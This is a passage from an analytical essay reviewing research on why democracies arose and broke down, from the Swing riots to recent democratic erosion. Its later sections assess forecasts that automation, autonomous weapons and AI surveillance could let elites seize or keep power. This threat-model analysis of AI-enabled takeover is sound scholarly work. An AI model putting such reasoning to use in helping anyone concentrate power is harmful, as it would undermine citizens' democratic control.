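The matching method compares constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none. The last method uses the fact that the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they began. A town's distance from Sevenoaks affected how many riots it had, but presumably didn't otherwise affect how its voters felt about parliament.

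Aidt and Franck say the regression explains about half of the Whigs' gain, but its estimate of 4.5 points is only a third of the 13.7-point gain. The distance method seems to overestimate the effect of the riots, since it implies that without them the Whigs would have won only about 33 percent of the seats, far fewer than in 1830. It also depends on the choice of controls, because distance from Sevenoaks becomes a weak predictor of riots when Aidt and Franck add latitude and longitude.

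The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The riots did not predict the Whigs' results in 1826 or in 1830, when most of the riots had yet to happen. Earlier food and labour riots did not predict the 1831 result either, so the Whigs' gains probably weren't just a feature of places prone to unrest. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters were reacting to riots they had seen or heard about from neighbours.

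But the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Great Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, and the new voters were property owners and better-off tenants. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, the rich give the vote to the people who threaten them, because those people would not trust a promise of future payments. Aidt and Franck suggest that English voters instead hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. This is closer to the versions of the theory that include a middle class, in which the rich can split an alliance against them.

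The government also sent troops to put down the riots, with the Tories' tacit support. Repression and reform are alternatives in the model, but in England the same government used force against the labourers and offered the vote to people of higher social standing.

Members of parliament also had other reasons to support reform. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the vote that the bill survived by a majority of one. They found that violent unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest had none. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important, and some members backed the bill out of political expedience, especially those from counties that would gain seats. The majority was so narrow that any of these could have decided the vote. The Swing riots probably helped the Whigs win the election that followed,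 but they can't explain why the Whigs had proposed reform. The party had favoured a limited version for years, partly because it expected the new voters to support aristocratic Whig rule.

### Revolutions in other countries

On 18 March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, King Frederick VII of Denmark faced a restless crowd outside his palace and promised reforms that included a wider vote. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) asked whether other European rulers also extended the vote in response to revolutions abroad between 1820 and 1938.

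In their model, neither the rulers nor their opponents know whether conditions favour a revolution. A successful revolution in a similar country tells both sides that they probably do. The opponents become readier to revolt, and the rulers respond by extending the vote or by using force. They extend the vote if

σ > (a − d) / (1 − β),

where σ is the cost of putting down the threat, a and d are what the rulers get each year under autocracy and under democracy, and β is how much they value next year compared with this one. If β is 0.9, losing 1 every year counts as much as losing 10 today. Force can therefore be the cheaper choice even when a crackdown costs the rulers several years' worth of what democracy would take from them.

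To test this, Aidt and Jensen recorded the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries (the share of all adults once women could vote). They identified 16 major revolutionary events, in which at least two armed groups with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state for a month or more. For each country, they left out its own revolutions, and in some versions of the test they gave more weight to events in countries that were nearby or had a related language.

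Aidt and Jensen found that one extra revolution abroad was associated with an increase of nearly two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. They put the long-run effect at around 30 points, but in an equation like theirs that is the effect of an extra revolution every year, indefinitely, and a single revolution has a much smaller effect.

They also examined the timing of reforms in a larger group of countries, and found that an extra revolution abroad raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75 percent. If a country had a 5 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year, an extra revolution would raise it to about 8 percent. That is a substantial increase, but most revolutions abroad would still not be followed by a reform at home that year.

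The spread of liberal ideas might have caused both revolutions and reforms. Aidt and Jensen controlled for changes that affected all countries in the same two-year period, and for the number of liberal writers from each country, and the estimated effect of revolutions hardly changed. They also tested whether governments were copying each other's reforms. Reforms abroad had no effect on the share of men with the vote. In the analysis of when reforms happened, however, reforms abroad made a reform more likely, and including them reduced the estimated effect of revolutions. Some of the apparent effect of fear may therefore be imitation, although a ruler might also treat a neighbour's reform as a warning.

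The order of events mostly supports their interpretation. In 1820, 1830 and 1848, revolutions came before the suffrage reforms in every affected country except Switzerland, where constitutional change had begun after a civil war in 1847. The years after the Russian Revolution of 1917 are harder to interpret. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden all extended the vote, but the First World War had also disrupted politics across Europe, and Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war itself led to reform.

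Inequality may still affect how rulers respond to a threat, even if it doesn't create the threat. In the model, a revolution abroad has less effect where rulers would lose more from democracy. Aidt and Jensen found support for this when they used inequality to measure these potential losses.

### Droughts, riots and demonstrations

Researchers can also test the theory using bad weather, because politics doesn't cause it. Aidt and Jensen cite work by Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone, who used rainfall to study economic shocks and found that they led to democratic change. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about recessions. But the method doesn't test whether fear of revolt caused the change, which is the main question here, because a drought, like a recession, can weaken a government without making it fear a revolt.

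Aidt and Gabriel Leon studied that missing step using riots in sub-Saharan Africa. Aidt, Leon and colleagues discuss this and the European research in a column, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, and conclude that credible threats of revolution have systematically led to pre-emptive reform. Przeworski favours a similar explanation in *Conquered or Granted*, which relates riots and strikes to democratization around the world after the First World War. He used simple correlations, so he could include more countries but couldn't rule out other causes, such as an economic crisis that led to both strikes and reform.

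Alemán and Yang (2011) compare protest with inequality more directly in *A Duration Analysis of Democratic Transitions and Authoritarian Backslides*. They studied the years from 1970 to 1999 with a Cox model, which estimates how different conditions change a regime's chance of ending at a given time if it has lasted until then. They counted rises of at least three points on the Polity scale within three years, so some of these changes stopped well short of democracy. They left out most communist regimes for lack of data.

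Anti-government demonstrations were the strongest predictor of these changes. Inequality mattered only when there were demonstrations, and then the relationship was U-shaped, the opposite of what Acemoglu and Robinson predict. Inequality and demonstrations were also almost uncorrelated (0.0024). This is a problem for both theories, which assume that the poor have more reason to challenge their rulers where incomes are less equal.

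In one of Alemán and Yang's main models, demonstrations make a transition more than 200 times as likely, other things being equal, which is too large an effect to take literally. Demonstrations accompanied only 26 percent of the transitions and occurred in about a fifth of all observations. If these figures describe the same set of countries and years, transitions were only about 1.4 times as likely when there were demonstrations, before allowing for anything else. The rest of the estimate depends on the controls and on a complicated model with only 410 observations. The study is therefore better evidence that protest and inequality are separate things than of how much protest matters.

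### When rulers concede before anyone marches

Defenders of the theories also argue that a cautious ruler may foresee unrest and extend the vote before anyone protests. The share of transitions that followed a visible threat from below would then understate how often fear was the cause, because it would leave out the rulers who recognized the danger earliest.

Fear of revolt may have contributed to political change in the Netherlands in 1848. The country had nothing like a violent revolution, but the historian Stuurman, whom Aidt and Jensen quote, thinks the revolutions in France, Germany and Austria were the main cause of the change. Haggard and Kaufman's rule for later transitions would class it as elite-led unless the Dutch had recently mobilized for reform on a large scale.

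Haggard and Kaufman reply that researchers could find a potential threat in "virtually any case". Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model does allow rulers to concede before anyone revolts, because everyone in it knows how strong the threat is. But the threat in the model is temporary, so a defender of the theory has to point to something that made revolt more likely at the time, such as news of a revolution abroad, and not just to the number of poor people, which is always large.

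The defence is worth taking seriously where a hidden threat left some other trace. Private letters and cabinet papers are one place to look, because public speeches are unreliable. Grey wanted to persuade opponents of reform, so he had reason to talk about preventing a revolution whether or not he expected one. Even in a letter to the Home Office, the lord lieutenant of Kent, the Crown's representative there, may have exaggerated to get troops when he described the Swing rioters as people "who wish Revolution in England". But if rulers discussed the danger of revolt among themselves before deciding to reform, that would be good evidence for the defence, whereas discussing only foreign aid and their chances at the next election would be evidence against it.

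Timing can also help show whether fear of revolt caused a reform. A frightened ruler should become more willing to reform when the danger rises and less willing when it passes. Plans that were under way before the danger arose need another explanation. Britain's 1918 reform, for example, came soon after the Russian Revolution, but the process arguably began with a bill in 1912.

News of revolts abroad is probably the best test, since it can change how likely rulers think a revolt is before anything changes at home. This test would be harder to apply to the transitions around 1990. As communist governments fell, autocrats elsewhere had more reason to fear their own people, but they were also losing Soviet support and facing less tolerant aid donors. A dictator who allowed elections in 1991 could have been responding to any of these.

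### Where the theories may apply

Acemoglu and Robinson first developed their theory with nineteenth-century Europe and early twentieth-century Latin America in mind, so it may fit those places better than it fits the third wave. Haggard and Kaufman point out that the theory contains no such limit, and that the 2006 book also uses South Africa and Singapore as examples. In their view, distributive-conflict theories work only "under very particular circumstances", which the theorists have not specified.

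Distributive-conflict theories probably fit early Europe better than later dictatorships. Laws in early Europe excluded the poor through property and income requirements, so a government could respond to unrest by lowering the requirements a little. Many later dictatorships already let all adults vote, and their opponents wanted free parties and honest vote counts, which are harder to concede in small steps.

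The early steps were small, which also limits what the European evidence can prove. Aidt and Jensen argue that frightened elites offered as little as they could. Many kept voting public or kept control of an upper house that could block laws. Their studies show that fear of revolt extended the vote, but not that it made elites hand over control of taxes and spending. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote has to transfer that control for the poor to trust it.

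Organized labour may be one of the missing conditions, as Haggard and Kaufman suspect from their third-wave cases. Britain offers some support. The farm labourers of 1830 had no union, and the 1832 act did not give them the vote. By the 1860s, groups such as the Reform League could organize mass protests, and the 1867 reform gave many urban workers the vote. Organization may affect who gets the vote as well as whether rulers extend it.

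The statistical evidence that strikes led to democratization is weak. Aidt and Jensen note that a study by Kim linked strikes to suffrage reform in 12 Western European countries from 1880, but the link was not robust after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for shocks common to all of them. Alemán and Yang found that general strikes had no significant effect on transitions. They think this is because general strikes usually require independent unions, and in countries like South Korea and Taiwan such unions often could not call one until after the transition. Only 6.6 percent of the transitions in their data came with a general strike. Their finding does not rule out that smaller strikes, or the threat of a general strike, had more influence.

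If transitions from below depend on unions, that would support Boix's theory and weaken Acemoglu and Robinson's. Boix argues that unions and parties make repression harder, which gives rulers more reason to compromise. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor need the vote because their power to threaten the rich will soon fade, so they can't trust the rulers' promises. But a strong union can strike again next year if the rulers break their promises, so its members have less need of the vote as a guarantee.

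## Why democracies broke down

An AI power grab in the United States or Western Europe would end a democracy, so evidence about reversions to dictatorship is more directly relevant than evidence about transitions to democracy. Someone who wants to end a democracy has to overcome existing parties, courts and newspapers, while a dictator who refuses to hold free elections only has to keep things as they are. Their motives may also be quite different.

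Distributive-conflict theories predict that the rich, or soldiers acting for them, will overthrow a democracy when they expect to lose less from a coup than from the taxes voters would impose. If the theories are right, most of the governments that fell should have been redistributing income or preparing to, and the people who overthrew them should have been trying to stop it.

### How often elites struck to stop redistribution

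As with transitions, Haggard and Kaufman studied every reversion on the CGV and Polity lists for 1980 to 2000. They classed a reversion as an elite reaction if elites removed a government that depended on poorer voters and was committed to redistribution, or if they restricted political competition to keep a party with those voters and aims out of office. They classed it as populist if those who overthrew the democracy appealed to the poor and attacked the elite. In the remaining cases, either the takeover had support from all classes or one part of the elite was fighting another.

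| | CGV | Polity |
|---|---|---|
| All reversions, 1980–2000 | 19 | 20 |
| Elite reactions | 4 (21%) | 8 (40%) |
| Populist reversions | 3 (16%) | 2 (10%) |
| Neither | 12 (63%) | 10 (50%) |

Distributive-conflict theories explain breakdowns less well than transitions to democracy, just over half of which followed a threat from below. The share of elite reactions may be higher in Polity because a country's score can fall below 6 when its government restricts opponents without abolishing elections, and some of these restrictions count as elite reactions.

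With so few cases, classifying a couple of them differently would change these percentages noticeably. Still, Haggard and Kaufman would have to reclassify six of the other 15 CGV reversions before elite reactions became a majority.

### Bolivia, Ghana and Peru

Bolivia's 1980 coup happened much as the theories describe. Since the fall of a long dictatorship in 1978, militant miners' unions had clashed with conservative politicians and business interests. Hernán Siles, a left-winger, won the 1980 election. On 17 July, a right-wing military faction under General Luis García Meza removed the acting president, Lidia Gueiler, and took power in reaction to what it expected a left-wing government to do.

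Working-class protests forced García Meza's dictatorship out two years later. Distributive conflict continued under the new democracy until 1985, when an elected government harshly repressed the unions and pushed through an austerity programme. Democracy survived this time, so even in Bolivia severe distributive conflict did not always end it.

In Ghana, by contrast, Jerry Rawlings overthrew the elected president, Hilla Limann, in 1981 with the support of unions, militant students and left-wing movements. Limann's government had been facing strikes over unpaid wages and a tough austerity programme. Rawlings put representatives of radical left-wing groups on his ruling council.

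Boix discusses populist seizures of power like this one, but they don't fit the basic models. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have no reason to overthrow a democracy, because they already set the taxes. But Ghana's democracy was cutting spending, and workers may have preferred Rawlings, a soldier who promised them more. They had no way to make him keep his promise, and he later adopted the market reforms that his supporters had opposed.

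Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, closed congress in April 1992 and ruled by decree. (CGV dates the reversion to 1990, when he took office.) The army backed him, but some business leaders at first opposed the move because they thought an open dictatorship would damage the economy. They dropped their opposition only after he agreed to keep up the appearance of constitutional government. In a survey that year, almost 76 percent of low-income people supported his plan to change the constitution. The unions and the left were against him, but hyperinflation and economic collapse had wrecked their organizations.

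The rich did not lead Fujimori's takeover in Peru, and most of the poor supported it. Peruvians of all classes wanted someone to end the economic crisis and defeat Shining Path, a guerrilla movement. Distributive conflict was still part of the background, because Shining Path claimed to fight for poor peasants and the army wanted a free hand against it.

### Poor countries with restless armies

In many of the other cases, soldiers acted mainly for themselves. The officers who seized power in Thailand in 1991 resented their commanders and the elected assembly's attempts to control military spending. Left-wing parties had little influence there. In Nigeria, oil revenue collapsed in the early 1980s, and politicians, officers and businessmen fought over the remaining patronage. The army took over in 1983 after a blatantly corrupt election. These coups are hard to explain without soldiers' own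 interests, which Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out.

Haggard and Kaufman suggest that most of these countries suffered from a "weak democracy syndrome". The 19 CGV countries had an average income of only $980 a head in the year democracy ended. Thirteen had been through at least one coup in the previous ten years, and seven of those had been through several. Their economies shrank by an average of 1.6 percent that year. Sierra Leone's 16.7 percent collapse accounts for about half of that average, but 13 of the 19 economies shrank.

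Several of these democracies were barely democratic to begin with. Their average Polity score in the year before the reversion was 4.5, and eight were below 6, the usual cutoff for a democracy. Guatemala scored −5 before its 1982 coup. A theory about how elites respond to voters' demands can't be expected to explain much where voters had so little say.

These averages cover only countries where democracy failed, so they can't show how those countries differed from poor democracies that survived. Haggard and Kaufman cite other research that does make that comparison. Earlier coups made another coup more likely in both Latin America and Africa, and democracies were much less likely to survive after three consecutive years of economic decline.

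In *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?*, Slater, Smith and Nair (2014) challenge the theories more broadly. They argue that democracies in former colonies fell because their states were weak, not because of class conflict. Using data on 139 countries from 1972 to 2007, they found that countries with higher redistributive taxes had fewer coups and were less likely to lose their democracies. Authoritarian takeovers also did not systematically reduce redistribution from the rich. They reached the same conclusion from the history of Southeast Asia, where they thought the redistributive theory should work especially well.

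The tax result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, voters who fear a coup keep taxes low, so low taxes and frequent coups can go together even if the rich stage coups only to avoid taxes. What happened after the takeovers is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the rich seize power to escape redistribution, they should pay less afterward, unless they acted before the tax they feared was imposed. The Bolivian officers may have done that, but it seems unlikely that most coups came that early.

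### Why inequality can still predict breakdown

Statistical studies nevertheless tend to support the theories on this point. Houle's *Inequality and Democracy* found that inequality has no net effect on transitions to democracy but makes reversions to autocracy more likely. Houle argues that inequality gives the rich in a democracy more reason to stage a coup.

When Haggard and Kaufman reran his analysis with the Gini coefficient in place of capital's share of income, income inequality again predicted reversions, both for 1960 to 2000 and for 1980 to 2000, but land inequality did not.

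Other researchers disagree about which kind of inequality matters, or whether any does. In a preliminary conference paper, *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) found the reverse of Haggard and Kaufman's result. Democracies with high land inequality were more likely to collapse, and income inequality made no difference. This fits their earlier argument that landowners resist democracy, while people who are getting richer want it as protection against the state. They also cite work by Teorell and by Gassebner, Lamla and Vreeland that found no overall link between inequality and breakdown.

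Haggard and Kaufman's own cases show how much the results depend on the measure used. The table sorts the CGV reversions into thirds by inequality, excluding countries without data, and gives the number of elite reactions in brackets.

| Measure | Low inequality | Medium inequality | High inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 1 (0) | 9 (2) | 6 (2) |
| Capital's share of income | 3 (1) | 5 (1) | 7 (2) |
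| Family farms | 8 (2) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) |

The most equal third had only one reversion when inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, and eight when it is measured by family farms. But on all three measures, most reversions in the most unequal third were not elite reactions, even though the theories expect elites to have the strongest motive there.

Inequality can therefore make reversions more common even if few of them are attempts to stop redistribution. Suppose that 1,000 years of democracy in equal countries and 1,000 years in unequal ones produce these reversions:

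| | Equal democracies | Unequal democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Elite reactions | 2 | 6 |
| Other reversions | 8 | 24 |
| All reversions | 10 | 30 |

A regression on these numbers would show that inequality triples the risk. Yet elite reactions are only a fifth of the reversions in either group, and 16 of the 20 additional reversions in unequal countries are not elite reactions. Houle's result and the case histories can both be right if inequality causes reversions mostly in other ways.

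Haggard and Kaufman suggest that inequality may slow economic growth and keep countries poor, which weakens their governments and makes coups more likely. This is plausible for countries like Sierra Leone. But regressions of this kind usually control for national income, so poverty can explain only part of the link they show. Inequality may also lead to populist seizures of power like the one in Ghana, if poor people lose faith in a democracy that does little for them.

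### When class and ethnicity coincide

The breakdown of democracy in Burundi is one of the four elite reactions in CGV, but standard measures of inequality do not capture the country's main division, which was between Tutsi and Hutu. The Tutsi, about 15 percent of the population, had long dominated the army, the civil service and the economy, while the Hutu majority was clearly poorer. An elected Hutu president died in a failed coup, and his successor died in a suspicious plane crash. After Hutu rebels massacred more than 300 Tutsi in 1996, a military coup restored Tutsi rule.

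Houle (2015), in *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy*, tested whether inequality between ethnic groups makes reversions more likely, using survey data on 241 groups in more than 70 democracies between 1960 and 2007. He found that inequality between groups endangered democracy only where incomes within each group were fairly equal, and that richer groups were more likely to start a reversion.

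His explanation depends on what coup leaders can offer their own ethnic groups. Suppose a country has two ethnic groups of equal size, with average incomes of 40 and 60, and a flat 20 percent tax whose revenue is shared equally, so that everyone receives 10. If everyone in the richer group earns 60, each of them loses 2 overall, and a coup leader from that group can win them all over by promising to abolish the tax. If half of them earn 100 and half earn 20, those earning 100 lose 10 each and those earning 20 gain 6 each. Abolishing the tax would then hurt half of the leader's own group, even though the groups' average incomes haven't changed.

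Coups rarely involve long fighting and need much less money and manpower than civil wars. A coup leader still needs supporters afterwards, and Houle argues that ethnicity makes supporters easier to find and keep because people can't easily switch groups. This supports part of distributive-conflict theory, since the richer side does try to protect its income. But the struggle is between ethnic groups that each include people of different classes, and in Burundi fear of massacre must have mattered at least as much as fear of taxes.

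### How elected leaders weaken democracy

Since the late 1990s, elected presidents and prime ministers have been a greater threat to most democracies than generals. They have weakened democracy by harassing the press, taking control of courts or undermining confidence in elections, which researchers call democratic erosion or backsliding. Erosion differs from reversion because an eroding country may still hold competitive elections.

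Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. They took their cases from a list based on surveys in which experts rate each country's institutions. A country counts as eroding if the incumbent's attempt to gain power weakens both the limits that courts and the legislature place on the government and the limits that voters, the media and civil society place on it. They identified 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

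More unequal countries were much more likely to be eroding.

| Country | Gini coefficient in 2017 | Predicted chance of erosion in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 26.4 | 4% |
| United States | 38.4 | 8.4% |

The figure for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, was 31 percent. These figures are the chances that a country was in the middle of a period of erosion, which is much more common than entering one. The data contain 23 such periods in about 1,900 country-years, so the average chance that erosion would begin in a given year was a little over 1 percent.

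The link between inequality and democratic erosion held when Rau and Stokes measured wealth instead of income, used other sources for the Gini coefficient, or controlled for lasting differences between countries. The last test means that a country's democracy was more likely to erode when its own inequality was higher. Older democracies were no safer, and national income had a weak effect that depended on the choice of controls.

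Inequality explains less about the United States than Rau and Stokes imply. They write that erosion there "was not a random event" but had structural roots. Yet erosion occurred in about 9 percent of all country-years in their data, so the American figure of 8.4 percent is slightly below average. The risk also rose over time in all countries, which they attribute to leaders learning from each other. Hugo Chávez had Venezuela's constitution rewritten in 1999 to strengthen the presidency, and the presidents of Ecuador and Bolivia later did the same. But any worldwide change over the same years, such as the spread of social media, could produce the same trend.

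Inequality probably erodes democracy by making voters more tolerant of leaders who undermine it, and rich people's fear of taxes probably plays little part. Rau and Stokes think people who feel left behind lose confidence in courts, parliaments and established parties, and so care less when a leader attacks these institutions. Inequality also increases polarization, and voters who despise the other party are more willing to forgive their own leader for breaking the rules.

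Polarization predicts erosion well. Given one year of erosion and one year without it, each picked at random from any of the countries, a model that uses only polarization and the calendar year assigns the higher risk to the year of erosion 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the Gini coefficient raises this to 88 percent, so inequality seems to matter in ways that polarization doesn't capture.

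These leaders' records in office also fit the theories badly, because many of them offered voters more redistribution. Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador weakened democracy from the left, and incomes became more equal while they governed. Even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India favoured more generous spending than competing right-wing parties.

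The coding of erosion depends on expert opinion, and some political scientists doubt that such surveys measure trends well. Experts who read a great deal about backsliding may become harsher judges. But Rau and Stokes's list of eroding democracies largely matches the one in Haggard and Kaufman's 2021 book on backsliding. Apart from countries that lacked data when the book was finished, the lists differ only on India, the Philippines and Senegal, and Rau and Stokes got the same result on inequality when they treated those three as not eroding.

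Some researchers doubt that inequality causes erosion. Ansell and Samuels (2018) conclude that it does not put pressure on the quality of democracy, and Leipziger and his colleagues found no robust link between income inequality and democratic standards. Schechtl (2025) calls the research inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and looks at income instead of wealth. Rau and Stokes found that the richest 1 percent's share of wealth predicted erosion slightly better than income did. But their data include only 23 periods of erosion, so their estimates depend on what happened in a few very unequal countries.

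### The missing cases of rich, old democracies

Hardly any of this evidence comes from countries like those where people fear AI power grabs. The richest country among the 19 CGV reversions was Suriname in 1980, with an income of $2,536 a head. *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, recounts Przeworski and his colleagues' finding that no democracy had ever collapsed where income stayed above $6,055 a head (in 1985 dollars, and not directly comparable with the figure for Suriname). The essay adds that income generally mattered more than inequality for democracies' survival. South Africa and Brazil, for example, have remained democratic with some of the highest Gini coefficients in the world.

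Przeworski uses a version of the distributive argument to explain why democracies are more likely to survive in rich countries. The wealthy there can pay higher taxes and still live very well, but could lose everything in a failed coup. In a poor country, the wealthy would suffer more from losing the same share of their income, so they are more willing to risk a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson, however, have argued that the link between income and regime change is spurious. If they are right, other lasting features of rich countries may have protected their democracies, and wealth itself would not guarantee that a democracy survives.

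An absence of collapses also doesn't mean the risk is zero. Suppose rich democracies have lasted a combined 1,000 years without a collapse. If each country's risk were 0.3 percent a year, that record would still occur about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a country would have a 14 percent chance of losing its democracy within fifty years.

The pattern in very poor countries may also be a bad guide to richer ones. Only four of the CGV reversions happened at incomes above $2,000 per person. Two of these, in Turkey and Fiji, were elite reactions, and one of the two in Suriname was populist. Of the 15 reversions in poorer countries, 11 were neither elite reactions nor populist. An earlier generation of scholars explained coups in fairly industrialized countries, including Brazil (1964), Argentina (1966 and 1976), Chile (1973) and Uruguay (1973), as reactions to demands from below. Elites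 may react this way only where unions and left-wing parties are strong enough to frighten them, which is less common in very poor countries.

Erosion has reached rich and old democracies, including the United States, but by 2020 it had rarely ended in dictatorship. Of Rau and Stokes's 22 eroding countries, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by then, according to the dataset they used to decide which countries were democracies. Venezuela had been a democracy for about forty years when Chávez took office, so it is the closest case in their data to the collapse of an established democracy. Chávez was elected and drew much of his support from the poor.

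## Forecasts of AI power grabs that use these theories

Rich democracies have survived well so far, but their governments have always depended on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. People who forecast AI power grabs argue that this dependence could end. Some take their reasoning from Acemoglu and Robinson or from Boix, others borrow only part of it, and a few use none of it.

### How automation could undo the effects of industry

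The forecast that relies most heavily on Acemoglu and Robinson starts from their claim that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters or a lot to fear from a revolt. Its next claim is that industrialization helped democracy by giving elites less to fear from voters and more to fear from a revolt.

Elites came to fear voters less because industrial wealth is easier to move abroad than land and harder to seize. Peasants can divide up an estate and farm it, but a car factory stops working if it is divided. Employers also need educated workers, so they get some benefit from the schools their taxes pay for. Elites came to fear revolt more because workers lived close together in cities, where crowds form easily, and mass armies trained ordinary men to fight. Unrest also did more damage in an economy with long supply chains.

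Now suppose that machines can do all work better and more cheaply than people. The argument continues with these premises:

- Human labour is worth almost nothing, so strikes and refusals to serve in the army no longer hurt the elite.
- Automated forces can suppress protests, so a revolt is much less of a threat.
- Most people live on welfare payments while a small group owns the machines, so voters want more redistribution and the owners have more to lose.
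- The owners no longer gain anything from a healthy and educated population.

If all this is true, elites have little reason to share power and good reason to take it back. Democracy would then be limited to the period between industrialization and the replacement of workers by machines.

The third premise is stronger than it may look. In Meltzer and Richard's model, voters limit taxes because people work less when taxes rise. If nobody works, that limit disappears, although owners might still invest less or move their money in response to taxes. Voters might also be more willing to tax wealth, because it would look less like a reward for effort.

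The argument is weaker on how democracy would end. Most of its premises explain why a dictator would refuse to hold free elections, but in an existing democracy someone has to stop elections that are already taking place. The argument also leaves out culture, and because it relies on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, it can't explain any of the transitions that theory fails to explain. It assumes nearly complete automation, so it applies more to the next few centuries than to the next few years.

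History is also a reason for pessimism, whichever theory of democratization is right. States have existed for about five thousand years, nearly all of them were dictatorships, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred years. Other trends of that length have reversed. Some ancient Greek cities were fairly democratic for a couple of centuries before democracy disappeared there, and witch-hunting in Europe rose and vanished over a similar period. But Christianity and Islam spread and stayed, so we can't tell from a few examples how often such trends last. The long record of dictatorship also comes almost entirely from farming societies, so it is a good guide to the future only if automation brings back the conditions that made those societies undemocratic.

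An online essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It acknowledges that scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy, and claims only that industrial societies gave citizens many ways to put pressure on rulers by refusing to cooperate. AI could weaken that pressure through surveillance, automated production and autonomous weapons. Surveillance is the most advanced of these, since at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for it in 2019. This version assumes only that rulers treat people better when they need them, so it doesn't depend on elites fearing redistribution.

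### Soldiers and educated workers

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, also forecasts that automation will endanger democracy, but disagrees about how democracy arose. He accepts Boix's argument that elites tolerate democracy more easily when incomes are fairly equal and capital is mobile. But he thinks it unlikely that fear of being overthrown was "the driving force behind the rise of modern democracy".

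Von Knebel's main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Gun ownership is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the threat comes from numbers and organization. Polish and South Korean workers frightened their governments without rifles. Von Knebel also excludes revolutions and studies only transitions that rulers started or helped along, which leaves out many of the cases where fear of revolt would be easiest to see.

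Von Knebel puts more weight on war. Rulers who needed mass armies had to offer something in return, and most European countries that adopted universal suffrage did so around the time of a major war. A promise to reward soldiers after the war is hard to believe, so rulers offered the vote as a guarantee. This is Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem, except that the ruler acts out of need for an army rather than fear of an uprising.

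Employers' need for educated workers may also have helped, by making policies such as universal schooling attractive to them. But as von Knebel points out, the benefits of schooling take decades to appear and are spread across all employers, so no single factory owner had much reason to give up power for it.

He describes two ways in which AI could end democracy. On the economic route, inequality rises and the middle class shrinks, so voters demand more from elites who no longer need them as workers. The elites block redistribution, which worsens inequality and gives them even more to lose from democracy. On the military route, autonomous weapons replace conscripts and make revolts easier to suppress. The military route depends partly on the fear of revolt, which he had dismissed as a main cause of democracy, because easier repression matters only if rulers would otherwise have had to worry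 about resistance.

Von Knebel also thinks that democracies have outcompeted dictatorships, partly because they process information better. The Soviet government could not handle the information it needed to plan an economy, but a future dictatorship with AI might be able to. He considers this the advantage of democracy most likely to disappear. If he is right, democracy could decline without a coup, as dictatorships became richer and won more wars.

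Some of his points favour democracy. Autonomous weapons may spread to rebels as well as governments, which would make revolt a serious threat again. Economic growth from AI could also help, since democracies in richer countries are less likely to start declining. But he warns that rulers might keep the public content with generous services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such dictatorships could be the most stable of all.

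### What Boix expects

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) applies his own theory to AI and is more optimistic about rich countries than many of the people who cite him. He starts from the idea that people accept losing an election if they would still do better under democracy than by supporting a dictatorship. That depends on how equal incomes are, how rich the country is, how easily the wealthy can move their assets, and how hard it is to exclude people from politics.

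AI affects these conditions in different ways. It will probably make incomes less equal, which is bad for democracy. But it should also make rich countries richer, and wealthy people mind taxes less when they have plenty to spare. Boix also expects AI wealth to be mobile, because know-how can cross borders, so voters could not tax it very heavily. Von Knebel is less sure, and asks whether data and computing power will resemble oil, which has helped to keep some dictatorships in power. Both could be right, since a company can quickly move its software abroad but not its data centres.

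Boix concludes that a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich democracies. He counts 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with a per capita income below $2,500, and none in a country above $10,000. He also cites research in which high development cancels the harm that inequality does to democratic stability.

His other reason is that elections correct problems. If AI puts many people out of work, politicians who ignore them will lose elections, so governments will retrain workers, redistribute income or even block some of the technology. This works only if the shock is not too sudden and the rich have not captured the politicians. Boix worries about capture. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave between 10 and 15 percent of all contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

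Boix expects more damage in poorer countries. Many of them developed by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers, who may take production home once robots do the work. These countries' economies could then stagnate or shrink, which would weaken existing democracies and make new ones less likely. AI also helps dictators identify opponents early and repress them selectively, and Boix thinks they may one day have a fully robotic police force.

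He wrote this in 2021, before the current generation of AI systems, and thought AI would most likely replace everyone except highly skilled workers. Full automation is a harder case for his theory because his evidence on breakdowns comes entirely from economies that needed workers, and because elections can correct problems only while rulers still hold elections. In a note, he adds that AI might one day plan an economy better than markets do. Whoever controlled the state would then control everyone's income, and losing an election would be much harder to accept.

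### What Acemoglu now warns about

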